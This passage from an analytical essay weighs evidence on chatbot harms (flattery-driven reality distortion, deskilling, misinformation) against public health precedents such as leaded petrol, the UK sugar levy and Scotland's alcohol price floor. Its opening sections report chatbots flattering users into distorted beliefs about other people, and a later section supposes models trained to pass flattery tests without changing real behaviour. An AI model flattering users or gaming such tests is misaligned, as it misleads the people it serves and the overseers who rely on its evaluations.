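Anthropic's study is more informative about how the distortion happens. In a closer analysis of 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential for reality distortion, the most common mechanism was flattering agreement, and outright invention was rare. The most common subject was what another person thought or felt. Users usually asked for confirmation, got it and built on it, and the distortion grew over the course of most of these conversations. This closely resembles the drift that Li and colleagues imagined,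 but it happened within one long conversation rather than over a year of short ones.

The problem is also much more common than average in some kinds of conversation. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those about software development. Software development made up about 40% of all conversations, so the overall rate could fall just because programmers used Claude more, even if its advice about relationships stayed the same.

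Among conversations that users had chosen to rate, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May. Anthropic released new models that month, but Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to them, because the kind of person who sends ratings may have changed too. Users also gave conversations with moderate or severe potential a thumbs-up more often than average. That fits the experiments in which people preferred a flattering chatbot. It also means a company could make the problem worse by training its model on such ratings.

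### What a classifier can miss

For privacy reasons, Anthropic's researchers analysed each conversation separately, so their method is weakest on harms that build up over many sessions.

The count of actual disempowerment also depends on users saying what happened. Some people sent a message that Claude had drafted, regretted it and came back to complain that "it wasn't me". Someone who regretted the message but never came back would not be counted. Most people who had adopted a distorted belief expressed no regret, since they still believed it. Sharma and colleagues reasonably treat their figures as a probable minimum.

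A classifier can also overcount. OpenAI warns that catching a useful share of rare cases means tolerating some false alarms, and even a very low rate of false alarms can change the count a lot. Suppose a detector catches 80% of the users who are attached to the chatbot and flags 0.15% of all users. If it wrongly flags one ordinary user in 10,000, the true rate of attachment is about 0.18%. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, the true rate is only about 0.06%. Among 1.2 billion users, those rates amount to about 2.1 million and 750,000 people, though the detector would be right about more than 99.8% of users in both cases.

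Anthropic checked its classifier against human ratings, and over 95% of its judgements were within one level of the human's. This is a weak test because the scale has only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe). A classifier that rated every conversation mild would be within one level on all but the severe ones, which matter most. A first filter, meant to remove irrelevant conversations, also wrongly removed slightly more than a tenth of those with moderate or severe signs.

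Sharma and colleagues published the instructions they gave the classifier, so other providers could run the same test and compare results. Outside researchers could do so only with access to a provider's conversations. Even a perfect version of the test would reveal little about deskilling. Sharma and colleagues count the loss of a skill as disempowering only if people need that skill to see the world accurately or act on their values, so they would not count a programmer who can no longer write code unaided.

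### Doctors who look for cancer

Deskilling is easier to study in jobs where somebody checks the result. In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. A laboratory can confirm the findings, and clinics track the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) used this measure at four Polish clinics. In late 2021 the clinics installed software that marks suspected growths on the screen. As part of a trial, it was on some days and off others. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the software arrived with 648 done without it in the three months afterwards. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 28 years of experience. Their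 unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The drop is large, but AI wasn't the only thing that changed. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the clinics could take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that the heavier workload might explain the result, in comments published by Science Media Centre España (2025). Tired or hurried doctors miss things, and the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took. The patients also differed, although the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

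The results with the software switched on add to the doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those examinations, down from 28.4% before they had the software, though the difference could be chance. Randomised trials suggest that such software raises detection by about 8 percentage points, so either it worked unusually badly in Poland or something, such as a heavier workload, was lowering detection whether or not it was on. Deskilling could also do this if doctors had stopped searching for themselves even with the software on. Budzyń and colleagues point out that the trials may then have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors it had already made worse.

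Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no lasting loss of skill in a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through about 5,000 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped using it. Beginners found one in 31.9% of examinations before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, the beginners' final rate was no better or worse than their first.

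Two differences between the studies may explain why their results seem to conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so they may have paid less attention on the days without it, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it completely. If so, the Polish doctors mostly lost vigilance, which they could regain. The Polish study also counted adenomas of any size, while the Norwegian study left out the smallest ones. Doctors may miss small growths first, and the number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous ones) hardly changed in the Polish study, at 0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after.

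However, the Norwegian result doesn't rule out a moderate loss. For experienced doctors, its 95% interval extends down to a detection rate of about 23%, which would be a fall of 5 percentage points.

Other studies of colonoscopy are mildly reassuring. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, cites as reassuring a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' unaided detection did not decline after AI arrived. Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss of skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling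 in only one study, the Polish one.

That is very little evidence for such a common worry, and most of it comes from one procedure. A solicitor has no laboratory to check whether their letters are getting slightly worse, and a firm that wanted to measure the loss of skill would have to take the AI away from people with work to finish. AI researchers have hardly started to study the question. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched papers from leading AI venues and found none on deskilling.

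### Shared knowledge

There is no direct record of how well a society checks its claims, so researchers can only measure things that might affect it, such as how much text AI writes and how often chatbots are wrong.

The marketing firm Graphite ran a detector over 65,000 English-language articles from a public web archive for *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025). It estimated that AI wrote about half of new articles by late 2024, after which the share levelled off. But Graphite also found that people still write most of the articles in Google's search results. Detectors make mistakes, and the estimate doesn't measure how many people AI articles mislead, because it includes articles that nobody reads.

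People also seem to visit reference sites less. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in October 2025 that page views by humans had fallen by about 8% from a year earlier. It blamed search engines that answer questions directly, often with AI, and young people's preference for social video, but it could not separate their effects. Someone who gets a fact from Wikipedia through a chatbot may be just as well informed as someone who looks it up. But Wikipedia recruits its volunteer editors from its readers, so fewer visits could eventually leave fewer people to correct the articles that chatbots draw on.

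The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists in 18 countries assess about 3,000 chatbot answers to questions about the news for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). The journalists found a significant problem in 45% of the answers, most often with sourcing, and major inaccuracies in 20%. The broadcasters were assessing products that compete with them for audiences, and the models they tested are now well over a year old.

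In a more recent test, in October 2026, just before the American midterm elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven chatbots questions about how to vote. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) reports that 14% of the answers were wrong or out of date, including one in three of Claude's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been off because part of the test used its interface for developers, but the nonprofit says it got comparable results on the website. An error rate of 14% is too high, because someone given the wrong deadline can lose the chance to vote. Still, neither test compares chatbots with the sources people would otherwise have used. If a neighbour or a hurried web search is wrong 20% of the time, a chatbot that is wrong 14% of the time is an improvement.

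In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argue that fears about AI misinformation are exaggerated. They expect little effect from AI making false stories easier to produce, because there were already far more than anyone reads, and most are read by a small group of people who look for them. They also expect little effect from more convincing fakes, because crude ones have always done well with people who want to believe them. Messages that AI tailors to each reader still have to reach that reader, and tailoring adds little to their effect.

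Later evidence has mostly supported them. Meta reported that AI-generated material made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around major elections in 2024. The covertly political chatbot in the eight-week experiment also failed to reach many of the people it was supposed to persuade. These results should somewhat reduce confidence in the prediction that large numbers of fakes would overwhelm voters.

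But these arguments apply best to false content that somebody makes and then has to distribute. Nobody has to distribute a chatbot's errors, because people come to it with questions and read the answers. Someone who would never click on a conspiracy website may still ask a chatbot when voting closes, or whether their sister is being manipulative. The number of errors they see depends on how accurate the chatbot is and how much they use it, and hardly at all on their appetite for misinformation. The sceptics could still be right that the harm is small, since most answers are accurate and some will correct false beliefs. To find out, researchers would have to test what people know before and after years of use.

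### What 272 experts expect

Where measurements are missing, researchers can ask experts. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic.

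Under business as usual, the experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave 18 of the 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. False or misleading information, a diffuse harm, ranked fifth for average severity, with a 13% chance of catastrophe. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use, another diffuse harm, ranked 20th. But overreliance rose to eighth when every expert named the three risks that worried them most.

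Part of that gap may come from the scale, which describes harm in terms such as deaths, financial losses and damage to democratic norms. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that a security disaster may be easier to imagine in those terms than a gradual social change. A million people each losing touch with one friend would hardly register on the scale. Different people also answered the two questions, since only experts with relevant knowledge rated a risk's severity. A low rank for overreliance is therefore weak evidence that it matters little.

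The probabilities need even more caution. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining them as if the risks were independent, because the risks overlap and one event could count under several. Treating the 18 risks as independent, each with exactly a 10% chance of catastrophe, would give about an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030. The experts were also specialists in AI risk, some of them self-nominated, and such people tend to expect disaster more often than skilled forecasters do. Reading one another's answers can clear up misunderstandings, but it adds no new observations. The survey is good evidence of what informed people feared in late 2025, before Anthropic published its study of conversations or the Norwegian doctors' results came out, but it doesn't measure how many people have been harmed.

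The experts agreed more about who should act. They judged users and the public to be among the most exposed to nearly all of these risks, but assigned most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. One expert compared the problem to social media, where individuals share false stories but the platforms are "the best point of intervention". Saeri and colleagues did not ask the experts which interventions would work.

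## Evaluations of public health policies

Governments have dealt with alcohol, sugar, tobacco and polluted air for much longer than with chatbots. All of these harm people slowly and mostly through ordinary life, and nobody can trace the damage to a particular drink or breath. Governments have taxed some of these products, pushed companies to change the ingredients, restricted advertising and occasionally removed the harmful ingredient. Researchers have measured the effects of these policies, sometimes over decades.

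William Haddon, an American doctor who led the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, devised a way to list the options. Road safety had mostly meant telling drivers to be careful. Haddon treated an injury as the result of energy reaching a body faster than the body could absorb it, so the driver's mistake was only one in a series of causes. *Reducing Injuries and Their Results*, which he wrote with Susan Baker in 1974, cites a volunteer who went from 632 miles an hour to a stop in 1.4 seconds. He was properly strapped in and suffered no permanent injury, which suggests that a good seat belt can save a careless driver.

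*Tools to Assess and Reduce Injury Risk (Part 1)* sets out Haddon's ten strategies in order. Several act on the agent, meaning whatever does the damage, by eliminating it, reducing its amount, preventing its release, slowing or redirecting its spread, or changing its basic qualities. Others act on the surroundings, by separating people from the agent in time or space or by putting a barrier between them. The rest act on the person, by building up resistance, countering the damage or helping with recovery. The best measure need not address the deepest cause. A seat belt works even if a man is driving badly because of his divorce. Similarly, a provider can change a chatbot even though it can't cure the loneliness that brings someone to it. Haddon's papers date from 1970 and 1973, and Runyan, an injury researcher, judged more than 35 years later that they had stood the test of time.

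### How researchers isolate a policy's effect

Governments rarely randomize which places get a law, so researchers often use an interrupted time series. They record an outcome every month for years before the law, fit its trend and seasonal pattern, project both forward, and compare the projection with what happened. This method can't separate the law's effect from that of a recession that began in the same month, but a comparison with a neighbouring region that had the recession but not the law can help.

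Wyper, Mackay and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the impact of alcohol minimum unit pricing on deaths and hospitalisations*, used this method to study Scotland's minimum price for alcohol, with England as the comparison. Apart from an adjustment for pandemic restrictions, their model has roughly this form:

ln *S* = trend + season + *b* ln *E* + *dM*

Here *S* is the monthly rate of alcohol deaths in Scotland, *E* is the rate in England, and *M* is 0 before the law and 1 afterwards. English deaths help to predict Scottish ones, and *d* measures the remaining change in Scottish deaths after the law. A value of −0.144 for *d* means deaths were 13.4% lower than expected, because *e* to the power −0.144 is 0.866.

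As a check, Wyper and colleagues repeated their analysis as if the law had started six months earlier. If deaths had already been drifting down, the false date should also have shown a fall. The estimated fall was only 2.1%, which could easily be chance. This makes a gradual drift a less likely explanation, but it can't rule out some other change in Scotland in the same month as the law.

### Removing the agent

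From the 1920s, oil companies added a lead compound to petrol to stop engines knocking, and almost everyone in a country with cars breathed the exhaust. The US Environmental Protection Agency began to limit the lead in 1973, and in 1985 it ordered refineries to cut it from 1.1 grams a gallon to 0.1 by January 1986. The result showed in national surveys, where Americans' average blood lead fell from 12.8 micrograms per decilitre in the late 1970s to 2.8 around 1990, a drop of 78%.

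The surveys had no comparison region, but lead can be measured in blood, and blood lead fell as refineries used less of it. Part of the drop came from food companies giving up lead solder in cans. Researchers still argue about the later benefits, especially how much of the fall in violent crime came from children growing up with less lead in their blood, but hardly anyone disputes that the policy removed lead from petrol. Drivers lost almost nothing because refineries had other ways to prevent engine knock. The rule also applied to a limited number of refineries instead of millions of motorists. Even so, Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped only in 2021, nearly a century after doctors first warned about it.

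In the early 1960s, the British gas industry made most household gas from coal. This gas contained carbon monoxide, and poisoning by it accounted for more than 40% of suicides in England and Wales. Over the next decade, the industry switched to cleaner gas made from oil and then to natural gas from the North Sea, mainly because they were cheaper. The criminologists Ronald Clarke and Pat Mayhew showed that annual suicides fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while suicides by gas almost disappeared.

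Many people had expected those at risk to find another method, and some did. Gas suicides fell by roughly 2,300 a year while total suicides fell by about 2,000, so other methods may have replaced around 300 of them. This estimate is crude because suicides by other methods would have changed somewhat anyway. Some people credited better emergency care, new drugs and telephone helplines, but most other European countries had these too, and their suicide rates were rising. The most likely explanation is that many suicidal crises pass, so an obstacle that delays someone for a few hours can save their life.

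### Changing the ingredients

Sugar is harder to remove because people like it. In March 2016 the British government announced a levy on soft drinks, to start in April 2018. Manufacturers and importers would pay 24p a litre on drinks with at least 8 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres, 18p on those with 5 to 8 grams, and nothing on drinks with less. The government wanted companies to avoid the tax by changing their recipes and gave them two years to do it.

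Scarborough, Adhikari and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of the announcement and implementation of the UK Soft Drinks Industry Levy*, tracked the drinks on supermarket websites from September 2015 to February 2019. Just before the levy was announced, 52% of the drinks it could affect had more than 5 grams of sugar per 100 ml. By the end of the study 15% did, which was 33.8 percentage points below the earlier trend. More than half of that change came before the levy took effect. The share also fell 7.9 points below trend among fruit juices and milk drinks, which were exempt and served as the comparison. Subtracting that fall gives a more cautious estimate of about 26 points, which is still a very large effect.

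The soft drinks levy raised £240 million in its first year instead of the £520 million the government had forecast, because so many drinks were no longer subject to it. IFS's *Soft Drinks Bottling Line*, a 2026 report from an economic research institute in London, estimates that the levy cut the calories people bought by 18 a day per person, or about a teaspoon of sugar. Nearly 80% of that reduction came from new recipes, which required no decision from buyers, and the rest came from people switching drinks.

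It is less certain that they became healthier. *Associations between trajectories of obesity prevalence in English primary school children* (Rogers, Cummins and colleagues, 2023) used monthly figures from September 2013 to November 2019, taken from a national programme that measures about a million children a year at ages 4 to 5 and 10 to 11. Nineteen months after the levy began, obesity among girls aged 10 and 11 was 8% below the projection, or 1.6 percentage points. There was no overall change among boys of that age or among children aged 4 and 5, and in schools in the least deprived areas obesity among the older boys was 10% above the projection. Boys drink more sugary drinks than girls, so this is an odd pattern for the levy to produce. The study also had no comparison region. Tooth decay responds to sugar more directly, and the UK government's *Strengthening the Soft Drinks Industry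 Levy* (2025) cites a 12% relative fall in children's hospital admissions for extractions of decayed teeth. But it also reports that 22.2% of children aged 10 and 11 were obese in the 2024–25 school year, which cutting a teaspoon of sugar a day from one kind of product was unlikely to reverse.

Companies also set sugar levels just below the tax threshold. Before the levy, about 2% of the soft drinks sold, by volume, had between 4.5 and 5 grams of sugar. Afterwards about 10% did. The government will lower the threshold to 4.5 grams in January 2028 and include milk drinks with added sugar. It had proposed 4 grams, but manufacturers complained that it was unfairly changing the target, that customers would reject the taste, and that cakes and biscuits would still be untaxed. IFS expects the reform to save 0.3 calories a day, a sixtieth of the original effect, because a company can avoid the tax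 on a 4.9-gram drink by removing half a gram. The reform could also raise demand for the sweetest drinks, because their tax won't change while the tax on less sweet drinks rises.

Voluntary schemes have done less than the levy. Scarborough and colleagues compare it with a British campaign that reduced salt in common foods by 7% between 2006 and 2011, and with an Austrian campaign that raised the number of drinks under a sugar target by 13% in seven years. The products and countries differed, but the levy worked so much faster that its financial incentive probably explains the difference.

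### Raising the price

Distillers can't make whisky without alcohol. Since 1 May 2018, Scotland has instead set a minimum price per unit, which is 10 millilitres of pure alcohol. At the original 50p, a standard bottle of vodka with about 26 units had to cost at least about £13. The minimum price mainly affects strong, cheap drinks from shops and hardly affects pubs, whose prices were already higher.

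Wyper and colleagues estimated that, over its first 32 months, the minimum price prevented 156 deaths a year (plausible range 69 to 243) from conditions that only alcohol causes, mainly liver disease. Hospital admissions for such conditions fell by 4.1%, which could be chance. The 13.4% fall in deaths looks surprisingly large beside a fall of only about 3% in alcohol sales, but it makes more sense given how much cheap alcohol the heaviest drinkers buy. *Public health impacts of increasing the minimum unit price for alcohol* (Holmes, Morris and colleagues, 2026) reports that the heaviest-drinking 4% of Scottish drinkers average 64 units a week, which works out at 21% of all the alcohol drunk. They buy 58% of their units for less than 60p, compared with 28% for moderate drinkers. Harm also rises steeply at the highest levels of drinking. So the minimum price applied to everyone but, unlike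 the measures in Rose's examples, it most affected the few at high risk.

The main dispute is about the comparison with England. *Let minimum unit pricing fade into the sunset*, from the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, points out that the claim of lives saved depends on a hypothetical Scotland modelled largely on English trends. In 2019 alcohol deaths fell in Scotland and rose slightly in England, and in 2020 they rose sharply in both. The objection is reasonable, but the estimated fall in deaths doesn't depend much on England or the pandemic. It was 13.3% when Wyper and colleagues replaced English alcohol deaths with deaths from genital and urinary conditions, which the policy shouldn't affect, and 13.1% when they left out the pandemic. The estimate for hospital admissions was much less stable and became a small increase with some comparison groups.

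The evidence is also narrower than the policy's supporters sometimes implied. The Scottish Government said in a press release that 40 independent publications showed the policy had reduced harm. The UK Statistics Authority pointed out that only eight of the 40 had examined health, and only one of those, the study by Wyper and colleagues, had found a benefit in deaths and hospital admissions. The other seven found no consistent effect on outcomes such as ambulance callouts. The Scottish Government, which also funded the Wyper study, has since corrected the release. The reduction in deaths is probably real, but it would be more convincing if a second team had found it using other data.

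Minimum unit pricing may have done little for people who were already dependent on alcohol. Buykx, Perkins and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of Scotland's minimum unit pricing for alcohol policy*, interviewed 706 people in treatment for drinking problems in Scotland and northern England. The share of the Scottish group who paid an average of less than 50p a unit dropped from 61% to 6% within nine months. The Scottish group drank 188 units a week before the policy, 168 soon after it and 192 later, and these changes didn't differ significantly from those in England. The researchers planned the sample to detect a 20% fall, so they could have missed a smaller one. Holmes and colleagues argue that deaths from liver disease could not have fallen so quickly unless some people who were already ill drank less. Both could be right if the people who cut down were mostly not in treatment.

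There are also signs of harm. Admissions for acute problems such as intoxication were 9.9% higher than expected. This may be chance, but the increase appeared in almost every subgroup. Some people may have eaten less to pay for alcohol, or switched from cider to spirits and got drunk faster. Acute cases are a small part of the total, so the overall effect was still favourable.

Inflation weakens a price floor unless the government keeps raising it. Scotland raised its floor from 50p to 65p in September 2024, slightly above the 63p needed to match the original value by the end of that year. Holmes and colleagues predict that the increase will cut drinking by 12% and prevent 3,385 deaths over 20 years, compared with a floor that had kept its original value. In their model, the first floor reduces drinking by about 5%, but the measured fall in sales was 3 to 3.5%, so the forecast may be too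 high.

A policy like this can work and still look like a failure. In Scotland, 1,152 people died from conditions caused entirely by alcohol in 2025, the lowest number since the pandemic began but about 13% more than the 1,020 who died in 2019, according to National Records of Scotland's *Alcohol-specific deaths fall 3%* (2026). In England, deaths rose by 29% over the same period, to 7,776, according to the Institute of Alcohol Studies' *Alcohol-specific deaths rise in England in 2025* (2026). The difference is only weak evidence that Scotland's price floor worked, because the floor was already in place in 2019. But someone who saw only the Scottish totals might think it had done nothing.

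### Limiting promotion

Advertising bans change people's surroundings without restricting the product itself. In a study of 22 rich countries from 1970 to 1992, Henry Saffer and Frank Chaloupka found that comprehensive bans on tobacco advertising substantially reduced smoking, while partial bans had little effect. Companies barred from television may have spent the money on billboards, sponsorship and shop displays instead, which would explain the difference. *The impact of tobacco control policies on smoking initiation* compares this result with a later study of 52 countries by Evan Blecher, who found that both kinds of ban reduced smoking.

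Reviews of advertising bans have been less favourable. *Impact of Tobacco Control Interventions on Smoking Initiation, Cessation, and Prevalence*, a 2012 review, found too little evidence to estimate their effect. One Australian study it covered linked stronger bans to slightly more smoking among young people. *Overview of systematic reviews on the health-related effects of government tobacco control* covered four reviews of advertising restrictions, none of which found a clear reduction in smoking. *What is Learned from Longitudinal Studies of Advertising and Youth Drinking* concludes that partial and complete bans are both ineffective. Some older scepticism deserves less weight because, according to *British American Tobacco ghost-wrote reports on tobacco advertising bans*, the company secretly wrote influential reports from the 1980s which found that bans had made no significant difference.

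The findings are unclear partly because of the study designs. Countries that ban advertising often raise tobacco taxes and restrict smoking in public at about the same time, and foreign magazines and broadcasts cross borders. A ban may also work mainly on teenagers who haven't started smoking, so it could take decades to change how much a whole country smokes. *Optimizing Tobacco Advertising Bans in Seven Latin American Countries* gathered published estimates for its model, ranging from a 0 to 13.6% reduction in tobacco use per person for intermediate bans and from 5 to 23.5% for complete ones. Complete bans probably work better, but the evidence is weaker than it is for prices or ingredients.

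An advertising ban would also achieve less against chatbots. Once someone has a chatbot on their phone, it can encourage them to keep talking, and limits on poster or television ads wouldn't affect that.

### When the harm moves elsewhere

Two American drug policies went badly because of displacement. In 1995 the authorities shut down two companies that supplied more than half of the chemicals used nationally to make methamphetamine, which was about as good a chokepoint as drug enforcement gets. In *The War on Drugs*, the economists Carlos Dobkin and Nancy Nicosia (2009) tracked monthly prices, hospital admissions and arrests. They found that the price tripled, purity fell from 90% to 20%, and amphetamine-related hospital admissions in California halved. But producers found other sources, and the price returned to normal within four months. Purity and admissions were almost back to their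 earlier levels within eighteen months. Dobkin and Nicosia found no substantial fall in property or violent crime even during the shortage.

The other policy changed a product. In August 2010 Purdue Pharma replaced its painkiller OxyContin with a version that was much harder to crush, and so harder to misuse. Abby Alpert, David Powell and Rosalie Pacula (2018) compared states where many people had misused OxyContin with states where few had. OxyContin misuse fell more in the high-misuse states, but heroin deaths also rose more there. Earlier misuse of other painkillers didn't predict the same rise, which makes a general spread of heroin a less likely explanation. William Evans, Ethan Lieber and Patrick Power (2019) estimated that for each opioid death the new pill prevented, one more person died from heroin.

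A restriction removes a share 1 − *mh* of the harm it targets, where *m* is the share of harmful use that moves to a substitute and *h* is the substitute's harm relative to the original. It backfires when *mh* exceeds 1. If a tenth of users move to something equally harmful, 90% of the benefit remains. If the substitute is four times as harmful, the benefit disappears when a quarter of users switch, and the harm doubles when half do. For coal gas, *m* was perhaps 0.13 and *h* about 1. For OxyContin, *mh* was about 1, on the estimate by Evans and colleagues.

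Part of the difference is that a suicidal crisis often ends within days, while addiction lasts and drives people to look for a replacement. The OxyContin change harmed people who were already addicted, but the new pill may have kept others from starting. A study of deaths in the first few years would mostly miss that benefit.

For most chatbot users, *m* is probably small, since people rarely change products over a default they hardly notice, but it may be much larger among those who are emotionally attached to a chatbot. Someone who moves to a chatbot that flatters just as much is no worse off, so *h* is 1. But *h* rises above 1 if the replacement lacks the safeguards that a large provider has for users in crisis. These risks are a reason to change defaults early, before more people become dependent, and to be careful with proposals to recall companion chatbots from people who already rely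 on them.

### Whether chatbots have an equivalent of sugar

The clearest successes share several features that chatbots have only in part.

| | Can a regulator measure the agent? | Does less of it mean less harm? | Is there a unit for a rule? | Can the law reach the makers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | Yes, in fuel and in blood | Yes | Grams per gallon | Yes: refineries |
| Coal gas | Yes | Yes | None needed: the whole supply changed | Yes: one nationalised industry |
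| Sugary drinks | Yes | Yes for sugar bought, less clearly for obesity | Grams per 100 ml | Yes: manufacturers and importers |
| Cheap alcohol | Yes | Yes, most steeply for heavy drinkers | 10 ml of pure alcohol | Yes: licensed sellers |
| Chatbot flattery | Partly: it depends on whether the user deserved the praise | Probably, on evidence from trials lasting weeks | None agreed | Mostly: large providers, but not everyone who runs an open-weight model |
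| Deskilling through chatbots | Only by testing people without the tool | Unknown | None | As for flattery, but the useful work is itself the cause |

The amount of sugar in a drink doesn't depend on who drinks it, but whether a chatbot's praise is flattery depends on what it is praising. If a chatbot tells a student that her essay is excellent, a regulator has to judge the essay to know whether the praise is accurate. A chatbot's warmth is easier to adjust, but the British trial found that reducing it doesn't always reduce attachment.

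Harmful chatbot use is also hard to tax. A government could tax minutes or messages, but an hour spent learning algebra would be taxed the same as an hour spent dwelling on a grievance. Subscriptions usually cost the same regardless of use, and many people pay nothing, so chatbots have no equivalent of the cheap units of alcohol that heavy drinkers buy. A tax on messages would make heavy use more expensive, but it would also fall on people writing software, who are many of the heaviest users.

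A score on a standard test of flattery might be a better unit. Providers would probably tune their models to score just inside the limit, as happened with the many drinks that ended up slightly below 5 grams of sugar. They might also train a model to do well on the test questions without changing how it treats people who are upset about their sister. Sugar limits don't have this problem, because a drink contains the same amount of sugar in the laboratory as in the shop. The regulator would need to keep changing the questions and check the results against real conversations.

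Wagner, Doerr and Schmit's *AI Governance* draws on public health to recommend starting with voluntary standards, because AI changes faster than legislators can define it. The paper is right about the speed, but the record on salt and sugar is evidence against relying on voluntary standards for long. Its more useful suggestion is that regulators treat a company more leniently if it follows an industry standard that experts keep up to date. The law then gives companies a reason to follow the standard, and experts can revise it without waiting for new legislation.

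Sugar is the closest model for chatbot flattery, because reducing either one leaves most of the product intact. People kept buying drinks reformulated with less sugar, and a chatbot that agrees less can still explain a tax form. Deskilling is closer to alcohol, because the harm comes from what people use the product for. A rule might discourage the most harmful uses, such as copying answers while learning a subject, but it would make the chatbot less convenient for some users.

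### Who decides what is good for users

Removing lead from petrol and carbon monoxide from gas overrode no one's wishes, because nobody bought the fuels for those ingredients. But people do choose sugar, whisky and agreeable chatbots. The paternalism objection is that a government that discourages these things is telling adults it knows better. IFS makes the objection in economic terms, arguing that people may sensibly trade some risk to their health for pleasure, and that a levy makes anyone who already understands the risk worse off. The price floor affected moderate drinkers on low incomes as well as people whose drinking was killing them.

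IFS gives two possible reasons to intervene. People's choices may harm others, for example by adding to the health service's cost of treating obesity. People may also make choices they would reject if they had better information or more self-control. IFS cites an American estimate that the average household would drink 38 to 48% fewer soft drinks if it had a dietitian's knowledge and perfect self-control. Both reasons apply to chatbots, but the harms are harder to quantify. A friend who no longer gets a call is worse off, but there is no medical bill to measure that loss. The people in the experiments who chose a flattering chatbot over a neutral one may have misjudged what was good for them, or they may have got the company they wanted.

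The objection is stronger for chatbots than for drinks, because conversation is closely tied to thought. A government can't do much with the power to tax sugar except change what people drink, but if it can decide which beliefs a chatbot should discourage, it could use that power against its critics. Rules about features, such as flattery or whether a tutor gives hints before answers, are therefore safer than rules about opinions. They still involve a judgement about what is good for people, but they don't require officials to decide which views on a subject like immigration are right.

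Wagner and colleagues point out that American policy on data and AI relies heavily on notice and individual consent, while public health ethics also considers effects on other people. A user can agree to talk to a flattering chatbot all evening but can't consent on behalf of a friend who is affected. The principles they cite, such as the common good, equity and respect for persons, don't settle how to weigh the friend's interests against the user's. Children are an easier case, since few people think a ten-year-old should bear sole responsibility for a habit that a company designed its product to encourage.

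For adults, the best reply is that somebody has to choose the default. At present a company chooses it, partly with revenue in mind, and most users never learn that there was a choice. A rule could require a less flattering default and let any adult change it. That would be much less restrictive than Scotland's price floor, which shoppers can't opt out of. But the people most attached to the old behaviour would be the most likely to change it back. Removing the option would affect them too, but it would also take a choice away from everyone who was doing fine, and some of the people it was meant to help would switch to other services.

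## Evaluations of media and platform rules

Television, games and social media resemble chatbots more than petrol or sugar do, because they act through what people see, believe and say to one another. Their makers can also change what millions of users get without replacing anything in those users' homes. Governments and companies have tried several ways to reduce the harm, and most of the measured effects are smaller than the sugar levy's effect on recipes.

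### Slow effects that researchers could measure

Italian law kept private television off the air until 1976 and then allowed only local stations. In the early 1980s the businessman Silvio Berlusconi bought many of these and combined them into a national network, Mediaset. It broadcast soap operas, cartoons and quiz shows, and had no news programmes until 1991. About half of Italians could receive it well in 1985, and nearly all could by the end of 1990. Berlusconi did not found a political party until December 1993. In *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV*, Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2019) asked whether places that received Mediaset early voted differently afterwards.

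Places with good reception might have been different anyway, for instance richer or closer to a city. The researchers therefore used the location and power of all 1,710 transmitters in 1985 to calculate the signal each municipality received and the signal it would have received with no mountains in the way. Because a ridge between a village and a transmitter has no obvious connection with politics, comparing nearby places that differ only in how much the terrain blocks their signal comes fairly close to random assignment.

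In the 2017 draft of the study, Durante and colleagues estimated that early access added about 1 percentage point to the vote for Berlusconi's party in 1994, and that the effect lasted for five elections, until 2008. The effect was close to 10 points among people who first received the channels before age 10 or after 55, the groups that watched the most. Those exposed as children scored lower on literacy and numeracy tests as adults and were less interested in politics. The older viewers became attached to the channels and later watched their news, which favoured Berlusconi. The age-group figures come from surveys, so they are less certain than the election results.

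Nobody could have found this effect by reviewing the programmes, since a quiz show contains nothing to object to. The 1-point effect reflects only a few extra years of exposure. Every municipality had the network by 1990, which left none without it for comparison, so the study can't measure the network's effect on Italy as a whole. Rose's example of a country where everyone smokes has the same problem.

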